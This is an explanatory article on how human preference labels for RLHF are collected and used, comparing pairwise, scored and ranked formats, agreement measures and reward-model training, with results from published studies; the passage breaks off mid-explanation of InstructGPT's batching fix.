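# How Human Preference Judgments Are Collected: Comparison Formats, Rating Scales and Annotation Interfaces

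## What are annotators asked to do, and what can be varied?

In human preference judgments, people record which of several AI outputs they prefer, or how much they like each one. Developers of language models collect these judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's responses, developers train a second model to predict those judgments, and the first model is then trained to write responses that the second scores highly. Companies also use preference judgments for evaluation, to find out which of two models people prefer.

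RLHF took its present shape in joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. OpenAI then applied the method to text, first to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), and then to a model that answers questions using a web browser in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). Two 2022 papers describe general assistants trained this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) covers OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) covers Anthropic's assistant.

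All of these teams had to decide what to put on the annotator's screen. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied what small changes do. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers the rule of thumb that relative judgments come naturally to people but carry less information than absolute ones, which are harder to collect.

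### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A says in one line to boil it for six minutes, then put it under the cold tap. Response B is three paragraphs long. It gives the same six minutes, explains why the white sets before the yolk, and adds the false claim that salting the water halves the time. An *annotator* (a person who judges responses for pay or as a volunteer) reads the prompt and both responses, then gives a judgment in the *format* the developer has chosen.

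To give a *score*, or absolute rating, the annotator rates each response separately on a fixed scale, perhaps 6 out of 7 for A and 4 for B. In a *pairwise comparison* she only picks the better of the two, here A. Many interfaces also ask for *preference strength*, such as whether A is slightly better or much better. A *tie* is the judgment that neither response is better, and a comparison without this option is a *forced choice*. An *attribute score* rates one named quality, so B would get a low score for correctness and a high one for verbosity. In a *k-way ranking* the annotator puts more than two responses in order. Given two further responses, C and D, she might rank the four A, C, B, D, which gives six pairwise comparisons.

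These labels hold different amounts of information. Anyone can derive "A is better" from a 6 and a 4, whereas nobody can get the 6 and the 4 back from "A is better". (In practice, scores and comparisons from the same people do not always point the same way.)

Annotation interfaces tend to combine several formats, and annotators often have to complete other tasks before giving their final judgment. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators score each response from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking all the responses to the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, because ambiguities are harder to notice after reading it. The WebGPT procedure was the most laborious of the three. Annotators rated the trustworthiness of one answer's sources and marked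 each of its claims for support and relevance, then did the same for the other answer. They then compared the two answers on several separate points before giving an overall comparison.

The question annotators answer can also vary. In the Anthropic interface, the annotator chats with the model, gets two responses at every turn, and continues the conversation from the one they pick. Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful and honest response when collecting helpfulness data, but for harmlessness data they asked annotators to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* response, so the conversations drifted toward harm. They later regretted this because they believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

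### From the label to a reward

The labels are too few to train an assistant directly, so developers use them to train a *reward model*. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training it on comparisons requires a rule that links the numbers to the choices people make. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

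$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that an annotator prefers A, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r_A - r_B$ is the *reward gap*. The chance that the annotator picks A is 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. The Elo system in chess uses the same rule, and Bai and colleagues note that one unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

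Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model currently scores A 1 point above B in the egg example, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chooses A and 1.31 when she chooses B. The slope of the loss shows how strongly a label moves the rewards, and its size is one minus the model's probability for the observed choice. That is 0.27 for a label choosing A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a label choosing B, which narrows it. Once the gap reaches 4, another label choosing A has almost no effect.

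In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person picks the lower-scoring option approaches zero as the score gap grows. Christiano and colleagues doubted that people behave this way, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. Bradley-Terry also gives each response to a prompt a single score, so gaps add up. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 4 above C, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to C is 98%. Bai and colleagues remark that one would expect the true gap between A and C to be smaller.

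The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The training data therefore don't establish that the egg answer, with a reward of 3, is better than a piece of legal advice with a reward of 1. Developers pick a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses their annotators had written. Shifting all rewards by the same amount leaves the differences between prompts arbitrary. The gap between two responses to the same prompt does come from the data, since it reflects how often people choose one response over the other. If they always chose A, the loss would keep falling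 however large the gap grew.

A *regression reward model* is trained on scores instead. Its usual loss is the squared difference between the reward and the annotator's score, $(r(x,y) - s)^2$, so training pulls the reward of A toward 6 and that of B toward 4. A single response can be labeled on its own, the scale sets the zero point, and rewards for different prompts are comparable to the extent that annotators use the scale alike. If one annotator gives a 6 where another would give a 4, the model fits the average of the two. Comparisons avoid this problem because an annotator's general strictness applies to both responses and cancels out.

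After this the assistant learns from the reward model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model returns a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimization) adjusts the assistant to raise the total

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_0$ is the version it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from that version. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. At that price, a response that the assistant has become a thousand times likelier to write costs about 0.14 in reward, so a gap of 1 easily pays for it, and the size of the gaps matters. A simpler use of the reward model needs only their order. Nakano and colleagues got their best results by letting the model write up to 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

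### Formats in published work

For each of eight published interfaces, the table below gives the number of responses on the screen, the scale, and whether the annotator can declare a tie. The newest entry comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Lambert is the source for the number of points on the Anthropic scale and for the details of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on pairs of models) and the demo site of the research institute Ai2.

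| Source | Responses shown | Scale | Tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | two video clips of 1–2 seconds | choice of one | yes, and also "unable to compare" |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two summaries | 9 points, by confidence | yes, as indifference |
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | two answers with references | 5 points | yes, "Equally good" |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | four to nine | score of 1–7 for each, then a ranking | yes, encouraged |
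| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) | two, at every turn of a chat | 8 points | no |
| Arena, early version | two | choice of one | yes |
| Ai2 demo site | one | thumbs up or down | does not apply |
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3-Preference) | two | 6 points | no, but "Neither response is valid" |

Annotators usually compare two responses at a time, but there is no standard practice for ties. Much of what annotators enter also never reaches the reward model. Christiano and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues trained on ties as half a vote for each side, while Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties and then dropped them. Bai and colleagues recorded preference strength, but threw out every comparison with the weakest grade and weighted the rest equally. Nakano and colleagues merged "better" with "much better". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning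 and Human Feedback*, say that developers commonly reduce the label to one chosen and one rejected response, which makes training simple.

A dataset can contain ties even when annotators could not enter them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best and rounded their average, which gave some pairs a score of 0. They published these pairs but left them out of reward model training. Researchers have often excluded abstentions too. For example, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a set of experiments on a grid-world delivery game, offers a "can't tell" button and excludes those answers.

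### How to tell a good format from a bad one

*Agreement* measures how often or how closely different annotators give the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people match. When annotators must choose between two responses, random choices would match 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced their training data, and Stiennon and colleagues report 72%. Bai and colleagues found what they called poor agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

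Agreement rates are hard to compare across studies because ties are handled differently. Nakano and colleagues report 73% agreement among annotators, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left out expressions of indifference when they compared annotators with researchers. Agreement rates also differ from the probability that a single annotator prefers one response. At a reward gap of 1, each annotator has a 73% chance of picking A, so two annotators choosing independently agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

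*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck. It is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, with $p_o$ for the observed share of matches and $p_e$ for the share that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. With two labels in equal use, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46 and 63% is a kappa of 0.26. An invented example with ties shows the calculation for 100 pairs of responses:

| | Annotator 2: A better | Annotator 2: tie | Annotator 2: B better | Total |
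|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: A better | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Annotator 1: tie | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Annotator 1: B better | 2 | 8 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

The two match on 30 + 4 + 30 = 64 of the 100 pairs. Chance would give 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 36% agreement, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.44. Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "A" and "tie" the same as one between "A" and "B". *Quadratic-weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, here 1 for one step and 4 for two. The average observed weight is (32 × 1 + 4 × 4)/100 = 0.48, the average expected by chance is 1.60, and the weighted kappa is 1 − 0.48/1.60 = 0.70.

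Wang and colleagues report a high quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Quadratic weighting suits the scale because it penalizes large disagreements, such as −3 against 3, much more than smaller ones, such as −1 against 1. The team calculated this figure after discarding outlying labels and removing every pair on which even the three closest annotators differed by more than 2 points. They credit the filtering for part of the result, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The 0.890 describes agreement in the released dataset, so it doesn't estimate how well two annotators agree when they first see a pair.

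*Krippendorff's alpha* follows the same logic. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful when each person labels only part of the data. With squared distances, it also comes to 0.70 for the table above.

*Consistency* is how closely a single annotator's labels match when she judges the same item again or in another format. It can be high even when agreement between annotators is low. For example, an annotator who always prefers the shorter answer is consistent, but she will disagree with annotators who prefer detail.

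The simplest way to compare formats is by time, usually in seconds per label. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare a pair of clips, while a WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes. Most of that difference presumably comes from the material and the required checks, so times are informative only when comparing formats that people used on the same items.

The last measure is the *accuracy* of the resulting reward model, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher reward to the response that a reference label marks as better. RewardBench, for years the popular test, measures this on ready-made pairs from chat, safety, mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that it was no longer useful, because the best models scored above 95% and some pairs revealed the answer through their formatting. In mathematics, the correct solutions put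 the result in a LaTeX box and the wrong ones put it after "# Answer", so a model could score well by noticing the layout. For some of the harder chat pairs, GPT-4 had decided which response was right, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Wang and colleagues switched to RM-Bench, which covers similar areas but is harder. The best earlier model scored 70.1% on it, and theirs scored 82.4%. RewardBench 2, a direct successor to RewardBench, also came out in 2025.

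Reward model accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so an annotation format that taught the model *how much* better one response is could improve the assistant's training without raising the benchmark score. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the reward is a proxy for what people want, and accuracy is a proxy for how well the reward will train an assistant.

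## Is it better to score each response or to compare two?

Pairwise comparison doesn't require annotators to share a scale, because an annotator's strictness applies equally to both responses, even if it changes over time. Comparing also shows differences that a short scale hides, since two responses can both deserve a 5 even when one is better.

A comparison can't show whether either response is any good. If both are bad, one still wins, whereas low scores for both would show the problem. Scores can also be reused to compare a response with any other. Five scores are enough to rank five responses, apart from ties, while comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Adding a sixth response takes one more score, or five more comparisons to pair it with each of the others.

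Scores can be converted into comparisons but not the reverse, so scores would always be the better data if both had the same kind of random error. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, connect this argument to the data processing inequality, a theorem that no manipulation of data can add information to it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that the argument depends on the assumption about error, which would hold if people compared two things by silently scoring both and choosing the higher score. Psychologists had reasons to doubt that people compare things this way long before reward models existed.

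### Choosing, pricing and seeing both at once

Louis Thurstone showed in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to measure quality without asking anyone for a number. In the version of his model that researchers use most (Case V), every item has a quality $w$, and normally distributed noise disturbs each comparison:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The curve is close to the Bradley-Terry one. Inverting the formula turns choice frequencies into distances. If 84% of people prefer A to B, then A is one $\sigma$ above B, and if 69% prefer B to C, then B is half a $\sigma$ above C. The gaps add up, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so A is 1.5$\sigma$ above C and about 93% of people should prefer A to C.

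People can rank two items differently when they choose between them than when they value each separately. This conflicts with this model, in which each item has one quality and any sensible way of asking should recover the same order. In a 1971 study, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets of similar expected value, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a poor chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet when choosing between them, but named a higher price for the riskier bet when they priced each separately. These *preference reversals* ran mostly in one direction, so random error doesn't explain them. A common explanation is that people answering in dollars start from the size of the prize.

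Hsee showed in 1996 that the order of preference can reverse even when people give the same kind of answer. He asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hardly anyone can tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a second dictionary for comparison, but it's easy to see that a torn cover is a defect. Hsee called judging one option alone *separate evaluation* and judging both together *joint evaluation*.

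Scoring one response at a time is called separate evaluation, and comparing two is called joint evaluation. In the egg example, B's three paragraphs might look thorough on their own but padded next to A's single line. It isn't obvious which judgment a developer should want. Users normally see one answer at a time, but they might still want the answer they would have picked if they had seen both.

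### Speed and error when there is a right answer

Shah and colleagues tested the two formats in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay, with 100 workers per task. Each worker was randomly assigned either a version that asked for a number for every item or one that showed the items in pairs and asked which had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. Taglines and search results have no true answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers contradicted one another.

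The error rates below come from the paper. The times are the median time for the whole task divided by the number of answers. The comparison version has half as many answers because each comparison covers two items.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, converted scores | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 8 | 7 |
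| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 11 | 9 |

Comparisons had the lower error rate in every task. The gap is widest for distances, where the converted scores were barely better than chance. Some of the difference is surely due to the units. A person can know which of two journeys is longer without being able to judge distance in miles, and the same is true of piano notes and hertz. A 1–7 quality scale doesn't require that kind of knowledge, so the gaps of 2 and 5 points for taglines and search results are probably a better guide to the gap for model responses.

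The paper also reports that comparisons were faster, and all seven tasks did take less time overall with comparisons. Individual answers were clearly faster only for spelling and distances. Most of the time saved comes from asking half as many questions. This helps a developer who wants to know which of two responses is better, since one comparison replaces two scores. The advantage shrinks as scores are reused. Scoring all twenty search results took about three minutes and gives an order for 190 pairs, except for ties. Comparing every pair would take over half an hour, though a decent ranking doesn't require all 190 comparisons.

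Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, later ran a formal test on data from six of these tasks, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted from scores. They pooled the two sets and repeatedly split them at random. Only 0.3% of the random splits looked as different as the real one, so the two kinds of data follow different distributions. The test can't distinguish between people judging the items differently and people only making more random errors when scoring, but either explanation contradicts the argument that scores contain all the information in comparisons.

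A comparison still yields only one bit, so lower error per answer doesn't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues worked out the theory for $n$ answers about $d$ items. With scores, the expected squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in one score. With comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error lies between two multiples of $d\sigma_o^2/n$, where $\sigma_o$ is the noise in one comparison. Both errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the choice depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are, and a bigger budget doesn't change it. The two multiples are too far apart to give an exact threshold.

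They also estimated item values from random groups of five workers, for the three tasks whose data allowed it. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three. For distances, the rank correlation with the truth (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from scores. Results for the sizes of the values were mixed. Comparisons about halved the squared error for distances, from 0.330 to 0.168, but scores had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes, at 0.350 against 0.358. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing, but preferences between chatbot responses usually have no known answers.

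### The same responses, scored and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) studied this question for language models, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers scored the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared the pairs and could also answer "equal", though instructions in the interface asked them to do so sparingly. Four workers judged each item in each format, and the analysis combines the labels from three of them.

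Bansal and colleagues then converted the scores into preferences and set them against the direct comparisons. The figures are percentages of all pairs:

| | Compared: equal | Compared: response 1 better | Compared: response 2 better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| Response 1 scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Response 2 scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
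| Total | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

The two formats match on 40.6% of pairs (the diagonal), which gives the paper's headline figure of about 60% inconsistent judgments. Most of these inconsistencies involve a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced "equal" and the other produced a winner. Outright reversals, in which one response scored higher and the other won the comparison, make up 14.2% of pairs.

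The two formats still agree poorly. Given the row and column totals, chance would produce about 33% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.11. Among the pairs where both formats picked a winner, they agree about two thirds of the time, for a kappa of 0.32.

Ties in the scores cause much of the trouble. About 80% of the responses scored above 4 out of 7, and annotators gave many 7s, so two decent responses could easily get the same score. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three scores and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same for this table, the rounding created more ties.

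The study also lacks a baseline, because it didn't repeat either format with a new group of people. The closest substitute comes from the comparisons, where the fourth annotator matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, the match between formats is 63.1%. Format likely still has some effect despite these similar figures, though the data can't show how large it is. The cross-format figure compares two groups of three, and groups are steadier than individuals, so two groups using the same format would probably have matched more than 63% of the time.

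The annotators' explanations suggest that the two groups looked for different things. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and set a long list of rules, and both responses broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses picked the second, one because it made more sense and the other because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored the responses separately went through the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. This fits Hsee's account, because someone who sees one response judges it against the instructions, while someone who sees two judges them against each other. But this is one example, and the paper's abstract describes an opposite case, in which accuracy mattered more in the comparisons.

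In a further control, annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. The resulting order differed from the order of the separate scores on 58% of the 500 pairs. Both rounds used the same scale, so the inconsistency can arise even when annotators don't switch from scoring to choosing. Seeing the other response could have caused it, and so could ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare the joint scores with the direct comparisons, and a match would have helped to tell these two explanations apart.

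GPT-3.5 was inconsistent at about the same rate when it judged in both formats. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses the same check to test language model judges.

### Do annotators agree more when they compare?

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgments of 800 machine translations of sentences from German TED talks, two for each of 400 sentences. Sixteen university students scored the translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen students compared them in pairs, with a "no preference" option. A quarter of the material appeared twice, so the researchers could measure each student's consistency as well as agreement between students.

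Agreement between annotators was low and nearly identical in the two formats, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons. Individual annotators looked more consistent when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The students found comparing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 out of 10 for ease, against 4.8 for scoring.

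Kreutzer and colleagues then applied a simple correction to the scores. They subtracted each annotator's average from her scores and divided by her standard deviation, which removes differences in strictness and in how much of the scale people use. This raised agreement on the scores to 0.28, above agreement on the comparisons. Avoiding such differences is the usual reason to prefer comparisons, but here they could be removed after the scores were collected. The correction works only if each annotator scores enough responses to give a reliable estimate of her average and standard deviation.

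Experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, in an experiment where the same people used both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked fifteen experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, with five experts for each type of painting. They turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement among the rankings and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

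However, the experts gave 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 scores, because for each quality, each expert scored a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. The team reports that comparisons still did better when it equalized the number of judgments. Kreutzer and colleagues measured something slightly different, since their alpha describes single labels, whereas a ranking built from 612 comparisons averages out many individual errors. Experts' judgments of paintings may also differ from crowdworkers' judgments of chatbot answers in ways that nobody has tested.

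The comparisons in the painting study produced a good order, but the paintings' positions on a scale had to come from scores. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to place the paintings on a 1–5 scale. The two methods differed by 0.16 points on average when the researchers anchored the scale to paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, and by 0.28 without those anchors.

### Which labels train the better model?

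Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. Rewards from the score-trained model correlated more strongly with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human reference, at 0.22 against 0.13 (ignoring the sign). They then used each reward model to train the translation system. Its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the score-based rewards and to 27.8 with the comparison-based ones.

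When the team repeated the experiment with artificial labels computed from the reference translations, the gap between scoring and comparing was much the same (28.2 against 27.8). The advantage of scoring therefore didn't depend on human judgment, and it isn't evidence that people give better information when they score. The number of labels may be enough to explain the gap, since scoring produced 800 labeled translations and comparing produced 400 labeled pairs. The correlation test also suits scores, because it puts translations of different sentences in one list, and comparisons within a sentence don't establish how translations of different sentences rank against each other.

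Bansal and colleagues found that which model appears better can depend on whether people score responses or compare them. They had too few human labels for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the two responses directly, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the score-trained model won 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people scored the responses instead, the score-trained model did better, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

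Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favors the model trained on it. The results from human evaluators support only half of this well. The comparison-trained model had a sizeable lead of 5.9 points under comparison, but the 0.7-point difference under scoring, on 553 prompts, is well within the margin of error. The evidence is more even with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and a smaller pair of reward models, where the score-trained one led by 47.7% to 42.0% under scoring and the comparison-trained one led by 47.3% to 43.9% under comparison. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the scores into preferences and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the loss function wasn't the cause. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so these results mostly show that a reward model learns to reproduce its labeler's judgments in a given format.

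*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset from the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer3-Preference, comes closest to a fair comparison of human scores and human preferences. Annotators read two responses, scored each on a 5-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much, with no option to call them equally good. Both the scores and the preferences therefore come from joint evaluation, and they match far better than in Bansal's data. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90.

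Comparisons still added information. One response was consistently preferred in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Bansal's table shows a winner in 67% of pairs with tied scores, but that figure comes from a noisier procedure. Both results suggest that comparisons pick up differences too small to change a score by a whole point.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench:

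| Training method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry on the choices alone | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry with choices weighted by preference strength | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points on a benchmark of 2,985 items, with no error bars reported. Wang and colleagues reasonably treat the two as tied. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, which for comparisons includes preference strength. The plain Bradley-Terry model, which ignores strength, scored 1.5 points below regression overall. It did worse on safety and the harder chat items but better on mathematics and code, where it scored 97.9% against regression's 95.8%.

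Training on both kinds of label gave the best result of the four, at 93.7%. The 0.7-point gain over regression alone is no more certain than the other small differences, but it fits the finding that comparisons separate responses with equal scores. Collecting both may also add relatively little work, because an annotator who has scored two responses side by side has already done most of the reading. Deriving one kind of label from the other is less promising. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on preferences inferred from the scores, with "comparatively lackluster" results.

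The two kinds of reward model also differ in how easily their scores can be interpreted, which RewardBench can't measure. A regression model's rewards mostly stay within the 0–4 range of its training scores, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The rewards of the team's final Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench responses, and their zero point is arbitrary, so a developer can't set a similar cutoff. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data and Bradley-Terry models for RLHF.

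## Is it better to rank several responses at once?

When responses are long, most of an annotator's work is reading, and ranking several responses at once produces more comparisons from the same amount of reading. An annotator who ranks four responses to the same prompt produces six comparisons from four readings. Judging the same six pairs separately would take twelve readings, because each response appears in three of them.

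Annotators who judge the pairs separately also have to read the prompt six times instead of once. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the practical reason for collecting ranked lists. Ranking the responses together saves more reading when the prompt is long. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, prompts asking for a summary averaged 424 tokens (words or pieces of words), while open questions averaged 89.

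As an annotator ranks more responses at once, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses she has to read, but the pair count overstates how much information she provides. If she ranks A above C and C above B, then A must be above B, so the third comparison adds nothing. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so ranking them provides at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information, whereas six independent pairwise choices could provide 6.

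| Responses | Pairs | Readings for one ranking | Readings for separate pairs | Maximum bits in the ranking | Bits per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 42 | 12.3 | 1.76 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 | 18.5 | 2.05 |

Rankings still provide much more information per response read, but a single error can affect several of the pairs in a ranking. Suppose an annotator would normally rank the egg answers A, C, B, D, but she misses B's false claim about salt and puts B first. This reverses two of the six pairs. If a different person had judged each pair, one careless reading could have reversed only one.

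A developer can also use the same four readings to compare two pairs from two different prompts. Those comparisons carry at most 2 bits, but the reward model learns from a second prompt, and counting bits doesn't show which option is more useful.

The number of readings also isn't a direct measure of time. Someone ranking nine responses will reread some of them, so nine readings is a minimum. Ouyang and colleagues say they used rankings to speed up collection. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the speedup, even in work from 2025 and 2026, with a controlled experiment that times rankings against pairwise comparisons on the same language model responses.

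### The middle of the list

Long rankings strain memory. For this reason, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) limit their analysis to short lists in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of short-term memory and a 2003 recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir to compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that limit, with nine responses. Any method of sorting nine items needs at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, and each response may be several paragraphs long.

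The middle ranks would be the least certain even for someone with a perfect memory. If the quality of nine responses follows a normal distribution, the best is on average 0.55 standard deviations above the second, but the fourth is only 0.27 above the fifth. An annotator who picks out the best and worst first will make the closest comparisons when she is most tired. Training a reward model on all the pairs gives "fourth above fifth" the same weight as "first above ninth".

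InstructGPT's annotators had already scored each response, so they could use the scores as a rough first sort, which probably reduced how much they had to remember. With each score, they also answered up to eleven yes-or-no questions (which changed over the course of the project), so a list of nine responses could require 99 such answers before the ranking began. The ranking itself may therefore have taken only a small part of their time.

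### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 training prompts. With 4 to 9 responses per prompt, this gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, including ties. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate training example, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training pairs at the expense of new ones.

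The model overfitted because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the training data, so the model updates its weights on the same text up to eight times. One pass over the shuffled pairs therefore amounted to several passes over the responses, and reward models of this kind overfitted when trained for more than one pass.

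The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element. The model computes a reward once for each of the $K$ responses, and the loss averages over every pair:

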